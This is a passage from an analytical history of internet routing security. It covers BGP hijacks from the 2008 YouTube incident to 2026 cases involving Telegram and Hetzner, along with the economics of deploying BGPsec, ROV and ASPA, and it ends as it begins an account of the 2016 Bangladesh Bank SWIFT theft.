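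That closed one entry point. Van Allen had already pointed out that "all you need are a few ingress' that do not filter". He doubted that anyone would fix the general problem soon, because the network ran mostly on trust and would not work if operators suddenly withdrew that trust.

### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, February 2008

Eleven years later, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube over content it considered offensive to Islam, as Dawn's *Bid to block YouTube caused breakdown* (2008) reported. YouTube announced its addresses as 208.65.152.0/22, and its website's three addresses all lay inside the smaller block 208.65.153.0/24. Pakistan Telecom, AS 17557, announced that smaller block itself to attract its customers' YouTube traffic and discard it. The announcement was meant only for Pakistan, but it also reached PCCW, the international carrier that sold Pakistan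 Telecom its connection to the rest of the world, and PCCW passed it on.

The times below come from *YouTube Hijacking*, an analysis by RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe, and from *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, a CircleID article by Martin Brown of the monitoring firm Renesys.

| Time on 24 February (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24, and PCCW passes it on |
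| 18:49:30 | 97 of the 170 networks that Renesys watches have the false route |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24, and about 40 providers drop the false route |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves of the /24, and 25 more providers switch to them |
| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number begins to appear twice in the false path, which makes it longer and less attractive |
| About 21:00 | PCCW withdraws the false route |

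Brown estimated that the false route reached a little over two-thirds of the internet.

YouTube's defence shows that a victim can do only so much alone. Announcing the same /24 as Pakistan Telecom could win back only the networks for which YouTube's path was better. YouTube also announced two /25 blocks, of 128 addresses each, which overrode the false route in routers that received them, but many carriers ignore blocks that small to keep their routing tables manageable. Of the networks that feed RIPE NCC's monitors, 112 received YouTube's original /22 and 105 received the /24, but only 21 received a /25.

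A hijacker can also announce the smaller address blocks that a victim is using to defend itself. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) describes how the Indian carrier Rcom did this to Telegram in June 2026, after Rcom's attempt to block Telegram in India had leaked abroad.

Announcing only small blocks from the start would not help much either. Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008), in *The Day the YouTube Died*, estimated that if everybody did this, the global routing table would grow to about ten million entries, and attackers could still capture part of the traffic.

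PCCW could have stopped the false route within seconds by comparing Pakistan Telecom's announcements with a list of the address blocks that Pakistan Telecom and its customers held. The list would have had fewer than a thousand entries. Public registries in which each network records its routing plans existed to help carriers draw up such lists. APNIC's *Is secured routing a market failure?* (2022) describes this early effort.

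But PCCW had little to gain from filtering. YouTube and its viewers suffered the outage, and Goldberg points out that filters of their own would not have stopped the route from spreading. Brown and colleagues remarked that filtering one's customers "only mostly helps everyone else", though it also spares a carrier from cleaning up afterwards. In Varian's notation, PCCW's own v was tiny, and it left out the sum of everyone else's.

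Goldberg adds that if every provider with at least 25 customer networks properly filtered those customers' announcements, a large fraction of the world's ASes could no longer launch a hijack. Filtering works less well between large carriers that exchange traffic as peers, because the list of routes a big peer might legitimately announce is long and always changing. On 8 April 2010, China Telecom announced about 15% of the internet's address blocks as its own for 18 minutes, apparently by mistake. AT&T received some of these routes directly from China Telecom, its peer, so a filter on customers would have missed them.

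### Signing every step

Engineers had proposed cryptographic remedies since around 2000. One part is a signed record of which AS may announce which block. This record would have exposed both Pakistan Telecom and AS 7007, but it would not expose an attacker who leaves the true owner at the end of the path and falsifies the middle. China Telecom, for instance, could offer AT&T the path "4134, 22394", as if it had a direct link to Verizon Wireless. The last number is correct, and the path is shorter than the real one through Level 3.

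Secure BGP and its later version, BGPsec, prevent this by having each network sign the message it sends to the next. In Goldberg's example, Verizon Wireless's AS 22394 signs a message that names the block, itself and the neighbour it is sending the message to, AS 6167. AS 6167 signs a second message, which contains the first and names Level 3 as the next recipient. Level 3 signs a third, which contains the other two and names AT&T. AT&T checks all three signatures.

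Naming the recipient defeats the attack. To offer the path "4134, 22394", China Telecom would need a message that AS 22394 had signed and addressed to AS 4134. Those two networks are not neighbours, so no such message exists.

BGPsec has two drawbacks. Routers have to sign and check messages as they arrive, which may require new hardware. Early adopters also gain little, because a path has full protection only if every network on it signs. If a tenth of all networks, chosen at random, have adopted BGPsec, a path of four networks, like the one from Verizon Wireless to AT&T, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fully signed. If half have adopted it, the chance is about 6%, and even at 90% a third of such paths still have a gap. The first adopter gains nothing, since it has no other network to exchange signatures with, whereas the first member to buy protection in the earlier ten-member example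 got 63 back for the 80 it spent.

### A plan to let the market do it

Phillipa Gill, Schapira and Goldberg proposed in *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (2011) to get round this by giving carriers a commercial reason to sign paths. Carriers usually charge customers by the volume of traffic, so they want to carry more of it. If signed paths attracted traffic, a carrier might adopt signing to win business from its rivals.

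Their plan covers signing protocols in general and has three parts. A network that has adopted signing must prefer a fully signed route, but only among routes equal in cost and length. Stubs, the roughly 85% of ASes that have no customers, get a cheap version in which they sign announcements of their own addresses and don't check anyone else's. Their providers install it, possibly with a subsidy. Finally, governments or industry groups persuade a few large networks to adopt signing first.

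The plan works because a carrier can complete a signed path almost by itself. In one example from the simulations, Sprint has already adopted signing, and two competing carriers, AS 8359 and AS 13789, offer it equally good paths to the same stub. Sprint's tie-break favours AS 8359. If AS 13789 then adopts signing and installs the lightweight version at the stub, all three networks on its path sign, and Sprint switches to it. AS 8359 later adopts signing too, partly to get such traffic back.

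Gill and colleagues simulated this on a map of 36,000 ASes, in rounds. In each round a carrier adopted signing if it expected its customer traffic to grow by more than a fraction θ, which stood for the cost:

traffic if it adopts > (1 + θ) × traffic now

In the main example, θ was 5% and ten networks adopted signing first. Five were content providers (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight) and five were carriers (Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent). In the first round, 548 carriers followed. By the end, 85% of all ASes had adopted signing, including 80% of the carriers, and 65% of all paths were fully signed. The ten formed a critical coalition like the ones Heal and Kunreuther described for airlines, except that the networks that followed them wanted traffic, not protection.

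Carriers gained little from competing for traffic, because the total was fixed. AS 8359's traffic rose to more than 125% of its starting level after it adopted, but the gain had vanished by about round 15. Only 8% of carriers finished more than 5% above their starting level. Those that never adopted did worse, losing 13% on average.

The effect required security to influence only 3.5% of all routing decisions. Only carriers, which make up 15% of ASes, had to favour signed routes, and about 23% of their choices involved a tie (0.15 × 0.23 ≈ 3.5%).

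It did need signing to be cheap. At a θ of 10% or more, the result depended heavily on which networks started. At 50%, with the 200 best-connected carriers as the starting group, 53% of ASes still adopted signing, but 96% of those were stubs whose providers had adopted it for them. The large content companies, starting alone, had about as much influence as no starting group. Some carriers never adopted signing in any simulation because they had no competition for their customers.

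Some carriers earn money on traffic that arrives from their customers, so a carrier could even profit by switching signing off again. In one simulated case, the Indian carrier AS 4755 received Akamai's traffic through its provider NTT as long as the signed path ran that way. When AS 4755 stopped signing, the traffic arrived through one of its own customers instead, and it earned more. At least 10% of carriers could have a reason to stop signing for at least one destination. Gill and colleagues also proved that networks might keep switching signing on and off forever.

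### Voodoo economics

Randy Bush (2011), a network engineer, attacked the plan in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, posted to the NANOG list on 4 September. He thought the model misunderstood the business. Prices had fallen so far, he argued, that carrying traffic between providers often cost more than it earned, and in the rare cases where providers had manipulated traffic flows, they had usually tried to get rid of traffic. He also thought the paper ignored the growing share of traffic that came from large content companies. He objected that the simulations assumed carriers prefer routes through customers, although several of the largest had preferred their peers for decades.

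Bush argued that security itself would persuade carriers, because it would mean an end to stolen data and YouTube incidents. The biggest obstacle was that the signatures depended on certificates from the regional registries that hand out addresses, so carriers would have to let a handful of administrative monopolies decide whether their routes were valid.

Goldberg (2011) replied about ten hours later in a message that Schapira also signed. They agreed that some carriers lose money on traffic, but said the argument required only that most carriers earn some revenue from it. They saw the falling prices as a sign of fierce competition for customers, and argued that security concerns and regulation could only add to the incentive. They had also run simulations in which five of the content companies produced up to half of all traffic, and others with thousands of extra links between those companies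 and other networks. They granted that some carriers don't follow the standard model of routing preferences, but knew of no other general model.

The reply answers the complaint about content companies well, because the simulations had varied exactly that. It is weaker on prices. If a carrier loses money on extra traffic, the same mechanism gives it a reason not to sign, and nobody outside the carriers had the contracts that would show how many were in this position. Goldberg and Schapira did not address the point about the registries. Bush hoped carriers would sign for the sake of security, but signing paths protects nobody until many others do it too, which is the problem that made the plan necessary.

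### What partial signing is worth

*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) works out how much safer the internet would have been if the plan had succeeded in getting half of it to sign its paths.

They assumed that every network already checked signed records of who owns which block of addresses, so an attacker could not claim to own the victim's. Instead, the attacker claimed, in an ordinary unsigned announcement, to have a direct link to the victim. They measured the share of ASes that kept sending their traffic to the real destination, averaged over attackers and victims on a map of 39,056 ASes.

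That share is at least 60% even if no network signs its paths. The attacker's false path must end with the true owner, which adds a step, so on average the honest path is shorter for more networks.

How much signing helps depends on where networks rank it against cost and path length when choosing routes. In a survey of 100 operators that Lychev and colleagues cite, 10 would put security first, 20 would put it after cost but before length, and 41 would use it only to break ties, as the 2011 plan proposed. The other 29 gave no answer. For each ranking, the table shows the highest share of ASes that could avoid the attack, whichever networks adopted signing. The last column gives the gain for traffic to 17 large content companies if those companies, the 113 largest carriers and the carriers' stubs all signed. Together, these networks make up about half of all ASes.

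| Where networks rank security | Operators who would do so | Most ASes that could avoid the attack | Largest possible gain | Gain for 17 content companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cost and length | 10% | Nearly 100% | About 40 points | At least 26 points |
| After cost, before length | 20% | 89% | 29 points | At least 9.4 points |
| Only to break ties | 41% | 75% | 15 points | At least 4 points |

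Signing is meant to stop attackers from offering falsely short paths. A network that uses signatures only to break ties picks the shorter path before checking them, so the attack still works. Under this ranking and the one that puts cost first, a network will abandon even a good signed route for a false one that looks better. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack.

In one example, a web-hosting company, AS 21740, has a signed route directly to Level 3, its provider. An attacker falsely claims to be directly connected to Level 3, and the claim reaches AS 21740 through Cogent, a peer. The false route is four steps long and unsigned, but AS 21740 takes it because it is free. AS 21740 cannot tell that the route is false, because most honest routes would be unsigned too.

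Large carriers like Level 3 are hard to protect for this reason. Most networks reach them by paying a provider, so almost any false route looks cheaper. If all 13 of the largest carriers, which buy connections from no one, signed along with all their stubs, about 20% of ASes would be signing. But if networks ranked cost first, destinations that signed would still gain less than 0.2 points on average. The 2011 plan wanted carriers of this kind to be among the first recruited, but Lychev and colleagues recommended starting with the next tier down. Even in that tier, the 13 largest carriers and their stubs would gain only about one point.

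The simulations also found networks that gained or lost because others signed. In one simulated attack on the music service Pandora, the 100 second-tier carriers, the content companies and their stubs all sign, ranking security after cost but before route length. AS 5166, a network of the US Department of Defense, does not sign. Before anyone signs, its provider Cogent accepts a false route from a customer, and AS 5166's traffic goes to the attacker along with Cogent's. Once Cogent and that customer both sign, they choose a longer, signed route to Pandora, and AS 5166 is safe too. Lychev and colleagues call this security externality a collateral benefit, and such benefits made up an important part of the total gain.

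In the same attack, a Polish provider, AS 52142, is harmed when other networks start to sign. At first it has an honest route of three steps through its own provider, AS 5617, and takes it because the false route appears to have five. When AS 5617 starts to sign, it switches from a short unsigned route to a signed one of five steps, which lengthens AS 52142's honest route to six. AS 52142 then takes the false route because it is shorter.

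Networks that put security first when choosing routes can cause harm in another way. In one example, Optus switches to a signed route through a provider it pays. Carriers don't offer such routes to their peers, so Orange Business, a peer of Optus, loses its legitimate route and has only the attacker's left. Such cases were rare in the simulations, and Lychev and colleagues proved that they can't happen if networks use signatures only to break ties. Operators liked this way of ranking routes best, but it does the least good.

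Networks would also have to agree on how to rank security against cost when choosing routes. If a Swedish carrier ranks cost first and its Norwegian customer ranks security first, a link that fails and comes back can leave both stuck on routes that neither intended, and the fault is hard to diagnose.

Operators did not adopt path signing. According to *Internet Routing Security* (2018), nobody was thinking about using BGPsec, because of the extra computing it would need. Lychev and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that signed records of who owns which address block, combined with filters on customers and monitoring for odd routes, might be easier to deploy and could protect as well as partial path signing. A network that checks these records can reject a false origin even if other networks on the path don't check them.

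## 2014 to 2026: large carriers begin to reject false routes

Checking only who may announce an address block takes two parties. The block's holder signs a record, and other networks compare the announcements they receive with that record.

A Route Origin Authorisation (ROA) is a signed record that names a block of addresses, the autonomous system (AS) that may announce it and, if the holder wishes, the smallest piece of the block that the AS may announce separately. The five regional registries vouch for the signatures. A network that carries out route origin validation (ROV) downloads the ROAs, checks the signatures and gives its routers the resulting list. An announcement is valid if a ROA covers its addresses, names the AS at the end of its path and allows a block of that size. If ROAs cover the addresses but none allows the announcement, it is invalid and the network drops it.

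If YouTube had signed a ROA for 208.65.152.0/22 before Pakistan Telecom announced part of that block in 2008, PCCW's routers could have dropped the false route without a list of Pakistan Telecom's customers, because its path ended in 17557 instead of YouTube's number. Under the rule on size, the smaller blocks YouTube announced to win its traffic back would also have been invalid, unless its ROA allowed blocks that small.

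If no ROA covers the addresses, networks accept the route as before. The engineer Job Snijders explains in a comment under APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) that if a registry mistake made all the ROAs disappear, networks that required one could no longer reach anything.

Clark, Testart and colleagues (2024) point out in *A path forward* that signing a ROA protects nobody until other networks reject routes that don't match it. Rejecting is riskier than signing, because legitimate routes can fail the check. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* gives the example of a company that leases addresses from an owner who never adds the company's network to the ROA. Kentik, a network-monitoring firm, reports in *China Rolls out the ROAs* that North Korea cut off its own tiny internet with a mistake in a ROA for its four address blocks. A carrier that drops such a route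 cuts its customers off from a real destination, and they will complain to the carrier, whoever made the mistake.

### Promises, then filters

In 2014 several network operators founded Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary set of commitments. Members promise, among other things, to stop false routes from their own customers and to record publicly which address blocks they will announce. To attract as many operators as possible, the founders let members check customers' routes against ROAs, against older and less reliable registries, or by private arrangement.

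By May 2024 MANRS members ran 1.7% of all ASes, and many of the largest carriers had stayed out. Clark and colleagues cite an independent audit of data from May 2022, which found that 5% of member providers had broken their promise to record their blocks and 16% their promise to filter. MANRS never became a minimum standard for connecting to the internet, because an operator can ignore it, or join and break its promises, and still connect.

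It may still have done some good. China Telecom, the source of the April 2010 incident, joined in late 2020. Kentik reports no major leak involving a Chinese carrier since then, though other carriers were also rejecting more false routes by then.

The registries have supported ROAs since 2013, but Clark and colleagues found little evidence that carriers used them to check routes before 2019. Randy Bush had warned in 2011 that carriers would not want to depend on the registries, and in North America that dependence was an obstacle. ARIN, the registry there, required holders of the oldest address blocks to agree that they had no property rights in them before they could sign ROAs. It dropped the requirement in September 2022.

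By late 2022 AT&T, Comcast, KPN and Arelion were dropping invalid routes. In May 2024 Clark and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 largest carriers they measured did so. Sparkle, an Italian carrier of the same rank, followed in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* (2026).

Large carriers began to reject false routes while many other networks did not. In *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer*, Hlavacek, Shulman and colleagues (2023) think the reason is commercial. A hijack takes away traffic that carriers are paid to carry, whereas a network with no customers has no such income to protect. This fits their 2022 measurements, in which providers were more likely to reject invalid routes than networks without customers. But large carriers also have more engineers, which could also explain the difference, and these data can't easily separate the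 two explanations.

### Signing and rejecting in 2026

Signing is now common. In May 2024, 51% of IPv4 routes (routes to the older kind of address) had valid ROAs, according to a monitor run by NIST, the US standards institute. On 1 April 2026, the monitor's figures were 61.7% for IPv4 and 65.5% for the newer IPv6 (Gorman 2026, *Routing Security Update*).

Between April and July 2026, China's national registry published ROAs for the country's main carriers, and the share of Chinese routes with ROAs rose from 4% to 81%. This helps carriers elsewhere reject false claims to Chinese addresses, but it doesn't mean that Chinese carriers reject false routes themselves.

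Rejection lags well behind. APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, measures it with a test block that switches between valid and invalid every few days, and looks for places that lose contact whenever the block is invalid. Hermoso (2026), in *Routing security in APAC*, sets the two measures side by side:

| | IPv4 routes with a valid ROA | Measuring points where networks reject invalid routes |
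|---|---|---|
| World | 60.3% | 26.6% |
| Asia-Pacific | 55.5% | 13.2% |
| Indonesia | 90.6% | Just over 22% |

The figures are from about February 2026, before most of China's ROAs were created. In North America, networks rejected invalid routes at 61.3% of measuring points. Hermoso attributes the gap between creating ROAs and rejecting invalid routes to risk, since creating a ROA is easy and safe, while operators who start rejecting routes worry about dropping real traffic.

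Few of the protected networks check routes themselves. To find out which ones do, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RScope*, announced their own address block and ran the server that published its ROAs. They gave one checking server a ROA that made the block invalid, gave all the others a correct one, and watched which networks lost contact with the block. Networks that check for themselves lose contact at different times, because each one's routers fetch the list on their own schedule, every ten minutes by default. If a whole group loses contact at the same instant, a carrier above them has rejected the route, as happened with 94 networks behind Comcast.

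Of the 21,827 networks measured, 2,942 (13%) were protected from false routes, but only 1,127 (5%) checked routes themselves. The other 1,815 were protected by a carrier upstream.

### How customers benefit without doing anything

A network learns of distant routes only from its neighbours. If a small provider buys its whole connection from Comcast and Comcast drops a false route, the provider never receives that route, and its traffic follows the legitimate one.

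The effect is largest with the fifteen or so carriers at the top of the internet, known as Tier-1 carriers, which pass traffic among themselves and don't buy connections from anyone. A false route that starts in a small network usually has to go through one of them to reach the other side of the world. In the terms used for the dykes, each carrier is a check on the path, and a single one that works protects everyone beyond it.

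Many networks meet at internet exchange points, where a shared machine called a route server passes routes among the members. Many exchanges now check routes on that machine, but members also connect to each other directly. Hlavacek and colleagues found that direct connections at the five largest exchanges carried on average 3.4 times as many paths as the route servers did. They concluded that checks on route servers protect members locally but have a negligible effect on how far a false route spreads, while rejection by Tier-1 carriers keeps the route local.

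A customer with several providers will still receive a false route if any one of them passes it on. When the false route is for a smaller block of addresses than the real one, the customer's routers will choose it, whatever routes the other providers offer. The customer is therefore protected against this kind of hijack only if all its providers reject the false route.

SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* (2025), an article from the registry that runs the Dutch .nl domain, called adoption by smaller networks less important because all backbone providers already checked routes. That was premature, since Sparkle did not begin checking until a year later. The importance of adoption by smaller networks also depends on which carriers are between the false route and the rest of the world, as an incident in June 2026 showed.

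### Telegram, June 2026

On 16 June 2026 India's government ordered the messaging app Telegram blocked until 22 June, because fraudsters were using it to sell what they said were leaked medical exam papers. The Indian carrier Rcom, AS 18101, carried out the order the way Pakistan Telecom had blocked YouTube, by announcing Telegram's addresses as its own. The announcements began at 07:17 UTC and leaked abroad.

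The main false route, to 91.108.4.0/22, reached only 1.6% of Kentik's observation points. Madory, Kentik's director of internet analysis, thinks this is probably because Telegram had signed ROAs for all its routes, so most international carriers dropped the false ones.

The false YouTube route of 2008 spread much further, but Pakistan Telecom had announced a smaller block than YouTube did. Rcom's main false route was for the same block that Telegram itself announced, so only some networks would have used it even if nobody had checked.

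Two incidents involving Twitter allow a cleaner comparison. During the military coup in Myanmar in February 2021, a provider there tried to block Twitter by announcing its addresses, but the announcement leaked and disrupted the service across the region. Twitter then signed ROAs for all its routes. About a year later, a Russian provider's attempt to block Twitter leaked in the same way, and Madory reports that the ROAs greatly limited the damage. After Twitter became X, a Brazilian provider's attempt to block it also leaked, but other networks filtered out almost all of the leaked routes.

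Some users outside India did lose Telegram. Rcom bought its international connection from FLAG (AS 15412), which did not reject the false routes. Two large Indian carriers, Airtel (AS 9498) and Tata Communications (AS 4755), did not reject them either. Madory argues that if these three had rejected invalid routes, the incident would have stayed inside India. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, also blames FLAG and Tata. FLAG was in the same position as PCCW eighteen years earlier, except that the information it needed to reject the false routes was now public and signed.

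Bhatia and Madory disagree about what Rcom meant to do. Bhatia considers the hijack a slip and thinks somebody probably added Telegram's blocks to a list of addresses that Rcom normally announces. Bhatia argues that a deliberate hijacker would have put Telegram's own number at the end of the path to get past the origin checks. Madory finds the intent fairly clear, because Rcom also went after the smaller blocks that Telegram announced in its defence. Both could be partly right, since Rcom evidently meant to capture Telegram's traffic but had no reason to want it from abroad.

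Four days later, other Indian providers were still announcing Telegram addresses, mostly IPv6, in the same way. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config*, saw no large international carrier passing these routes on, so the routes stayed in India.

### Hetzner, August 2026

Ten weeks later, a hijacker did what Bhatia had said a deliberate attacker would do. Softaculous, which makes software for web hosts, kept its update and billing servers on addresses belonging to the German hosting company Hetzner. Hetzner announced those addresses only as part of a large block, 162.55.0.0/16. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a false announcement appeared for 162.55.80.0/24, the smaller block containing Softaculous's servers. It came through the network NexonHost and its provider Zet.net, and its path ended in Hetzner's own network number, as a legitimate announcement's would.

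Hetzner's ROA allowed its AS to announce any piece of the large block down to a /24. As Madory (2026) explains in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, the false route therefore matched the ROA in both origin and size, so carriers that reject invalid routes had no reason to reject it. Nobody else was announcing the /24, so the false route had no competitor. At its widest, the hijack diverted about 72% of the 368 networks that feed RIPE's monitors, according to Softaculous's *Security Incident* (2026).

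The attacker next needed a certificate, which lets a browser or program confirm that it has reached the right site. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt issues one to anyone who can show control of the domain. It tests this by connecting to the site from several parts of the internet at once, so that a local hijack will produce conflicting answers. This hijack had spread so widely that all the answers came from the attacker.

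With a valid certificate, the attacker's server could pass for the real update server. Softaculous's programs did not yet check updates for the company's signature, so a small number of customers' machines installed a malicious update for Virtualizor, the company's tool for managing virtual servers. Softaculous can't identify exactly which machines, because its logs don't include those connections.

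The loose ROA let the false route spread, which defeated both Let's Encrypt's test and the certificate check on each customer's machine. A signature on the update would have been an independent check, because it doesn't depend on where the traffic goes. SecurityWeek's *Malicious Virtualizor Update Served via BGP Hijacking* (2026) reports that Softaculous is now adding a signature.

NexonHost and Zet.net could have stopped the route before any of this happened. Ben Cartwright-Cox noted on a RIPE mailing list that neither network's published list of routes included Hetzner, and assumed that nobody had filtered anything. Nick (2026) replied that it looked that way to him too. He wrote that there are no general tools for filtering customers' routes, so many operators update their lists by hand or let everything through until their first serious incident.

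The loss fell mostly on people who had made none of these choices. Hetzner's ROA left Softaculous exposed, and Softaculous's customers were exposed in turn because its updates were unsigned. Softaculous says it reported the hijack to Hetzner and had to press repeatedly before Hetzner announced the /24 itself, about twelve hours after the hijack began. The diversion stopped within minutes. Hetzner withdrew its announcement that afternoon, and the false route returned in the evening. Traffic was then diverted for another ten hours, until Hetzner announced the /24 again.

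Madory argues that a strict ROA, limited to the block Hetzner actually announced, would have kept the false route from spreading far enough to fool Let's Encrypt. Everywan's *The route hijack RPKI called valid* (2026) uses public records to show that Hetzner's ROA had been loose since at least March 2021 and became strict on 2 September, days after the attack.

A strict ROA can also block an operator's own emergency routes. Hetzner's emergency announcement was a /24, and it passed origin checks only because the ROA was loose. With a strict ROA in place, the most careful carriers would have dropped that route too. An operator with strict ROAs has to be able to change them at any hour, and the many operators who sign once and then forget about it probably can't.

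### Forged papers, July 2025

Origin checks also depend on a provider knowing who its customer is. In July 2025 an attacker posed as a small Indonesian internet provider, using forged documents and a domain name similar to the real one. A multinational carrier connected the attacker under the Indonesian provider's AS number without verifying the applicant's identity or who owned the domain.

From there the attacker announced other people's addresses in three bursts over four days, lasting about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. Some belonged to LACNIC, the registry for Latin America, which learned of the hijack after a user's emails failed to arrive. Each false path ended in a network number chosen so that validation would not mark the route invalid. Investigators at first suspected the Indonesian provider, but it knew nothing about the hijack. The speakers who presented the case at a 2026 conference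 apologised to the company.

Clark and colleagues had described this kind of impersonation in 2024 and warned that ROAs do not stop it, because the AS number in the announcement appears to be correct. To prevent it, APNIC advises carriers to call the contact listed in the registry before connecting a new customer, and to refuse letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge.

### Diversions that a careful network can't see

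A network can reject a false route and still lose traffic to it. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) describes a case from February 2025, most likely an accident. AS 17894 announced 203.127.225.0/24, which was part of a larger block belonging to AS 3758. AS 37100, which checks routes, dropped the false /24 and kept the legitimate route to the larger block. That route ran through Sparkle, which did not yet check routes and had accepted the /24, so Sparkle sent AS 37100's packets for those addresses to AS 17894.

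The routing table of AS 37100 looked normal because the network's origin check had rejected the false route. The check did not stop traffic from going astray, and it kept the engineers from seeing the false route in the table.

This type of diversion becomes more common as networks begin to check route announcements, and rarer once most of them do. The study behind the article suggests that the internet may now be past the peak. A network could protect itself by discarding all traffic to any address block with an invalid announcement, but attackers could then cut off real destinations by making false announcements for them, and carriers are reluctant to discard their customers' traffic.

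One network can harm others without announcing a false route. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues describe a case from 20 May 2025, when a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out a routing message with one corrupted field. Cisco and Nokia routers discarded the field, Juniper routers passed it on intact, and Arista routers reset their connections. More than 150,000 routing updates followed within ten seconds, and connections dropped at Starlink and Disney, among others. ROAs cannot prevent this kind of fault, and the affected operators could not check in advance how other operators' routers would behave.

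### Listing one's providers

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) makes it harder to forge a path that ends in the correct network number, without the heavy cryptography of BGPsec. Each network signs a list of its providers, and other networks check the paths they receive against these lists.

In the earlier Verizon Wireless example, suppose Verizon Wireless (AS 22394) publishes a list naming AS 6167 as its only provider. China Telecom (AS 4134) then offers AT&T the forged path "4134, 22394". Only a provider of AS 22394 should be offering its addresses to a carrier like AT&T, and AS 4134 is not on the list, so AT&T drops the route. China Telecom could insert the real provider and offer "4134, 6167, 22394". That path is as long as the legitimate one through Level 3, so it would attract less traffic than the shorter forgery, and AT&T would also drop it if AS 6167 had published its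 own list.

ASPA can also expose leaks, in which a customer mistakenly passes routes from one of its providers to another. It can work even if only one network along the route checks. In an example from APNIC (2026), a carrier accepts a leaked route, but its customer catches it. If Hetzner had published a list of its providers and Zet.net had checked it, Zet.net would have had grounds to reject the route from NexonHost.

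ASPA adoption is at an early stage, and few networks yet use ASPA records to reject routes. Snijders, in a review of 2025 for APNIC (2026), counted 87 networks with records at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. Servillo and colleagues give a later figure of 1,314, which is under 2% of the roughly 78,000 ASes. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites a higher share from the carrier Hurricane Electric, 2.54% on 26 July. Three of the five registries accepted ASPA records by July 2026, and the other two planned to by the end of the year.

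How urgent this is depends on the threat. According to SIDN, networks announce the wrong addresses by mistake about a hundred times a day, leaks happen perhaps once a day, and deliberate forgeries happen a few times a year. ROV addresses the mistakes. But in the Hetzner case a single forgery put malicious software on other people's servers, so counting incidents understates the harm the remaining ones can cause.

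### A reporting rule, or a safer region

The US government became dissatisfied with voluntary progress. The communications regulator, the FCC, opened an inquiry in 2022, and the departments of defence, justice and homeland security urged it to act. The FCC's draft *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress* (2024), published in May, would require every American broadband provider to write a confidential plan each year for signing its routes and rejecting invalid ones. Nine large providers would also have to file their plans with the regulator, along with quarterly data. A large provider could stop filing new plans once ROAs covered at least 90% of the routes it announced for its own addresses.

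The draft thus rewarded signing, already the easier half, and asked providers for little more than a description of their efforts to reject false routes. It also relied partly on the FCC's power over unreasonable practices by telecommunications carriers, and the FCC had classified broadband providers as such carriers only that spring. The commissioners voted in June 2024 to seek comments on the proposal, but it had not become a rule by January 2025, when a federal appeals court struck down the order classifying them that way.

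Clark and colleagues wanted to give operators a better option before regulators intervened. They considered it unrealistic to secure the whole internet, since some of its networks belong to attackers. They proposed a "zone of trust", a connected group of carriers that check routes at the group's edge.

Each carrier in the zone would confirm which AS number and which addresses each of its direct customers may use. It would drop announcements it knew to be false, mark those it knew to be true as "verified", and pass on the rest unmarked. Inside the zone, carriers would have to prefer a verified route to an unverified one for the same block. A forged path could still enter, but carriers would choose the real one over it. A customer would get this protection just by connecting to a carrier in the zone, which gives carriers a reason to join and a service to sell. Once ASPA records are common,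 carriers could also vouch for their customers' customers.

In May 2024, 581 MANRS members already formed a connected region that could be the basis for a zone that blocks false routes. Another 28,592 ASes, more than a third of the internet's total, were direct customers of that region. A zone made up of the 600 carriers with the most customers would protect a little over two-thirds of all ASes. Customers could still receive false routes through connections outside the zone, but between 30% and 60% of them have almost no such connections.

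Carriers may resist the preference for verified routes, because it would sometimes make them choose a route that costs money over one that earns it. Few operators in the survey that Lychev and colleagues cited would put security ahead of cost. Clark and colleagues ask carriers to prefer verified routes only inside the zone, which is easier to accept but still means giving up revenue.

The zone would not have stopped the Hetzner hijack either. The rule compares routes to the same block, and there was no verified route to that /24 to compare with the false one. Clark and colleagues leave such cases to ROAs, which work only if the holder keeps them strict. An attacker with forged documents could also get into the zone if a carrier failed to check them.

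Clark and colleagues propose that each carrier publish its routing data. Auditors could then use the data from a carrier's neighbours to check whether it had wrongly marked routes as verified. A carrier that broke the rules would stay connected to the internet but lose the right to mark routes as verified.

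## February 2016: the theft from Bangladesh Bank

Banks already had a network similar to the zone that Clark and colleagues wanted internet carriers to build. They send each other payment orders through SWIFT, a cooperative whose network links more than 11,000 financial institutions. A bank that receives an order can verify which member's system it came from. In February 2016, thieves sent orders to transfer $951 million from the New York account of Bangladesh Bank, Bangladesh's central bank. The orders passed verification because the thieves had sent them from Bangladesh Bank's own system.

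### One payment, three sets of books

A bank in Dhaka and a bank in Manila usually have no dollar accounts with each other, so they rely on correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks and make payments for them. Since 1973 Bangladesh Bank has kept dollars with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), a part of the US central bank that serves about 250 other central banks and official institutions. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), one of the largest banks in the Philippines, had no account there but had accounts with American commercial banks, including Citibank.

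Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), which opened a lawsuit in New York, traces several payments along this route. One of them, for $25,001,583.88, went as follows:

1. The New York Fed received a SWIFT message from Bangladesh Bank's system. It contained an order to pay an RCBC customer called Enrico Vasquez, and it named Citibank as the intermediary.
2. The New York Fed subtracted the sum from Bangladesh Bank's account and passed it to Citibank over Fedwire, its system for large payments. Fedwire transfers are often instant and final.
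3. Citibank added the sum to the account that RCBC held with it.
4. RCBC credited Vasquez with $25,001,573.88. The missing $10 was probably a fee.

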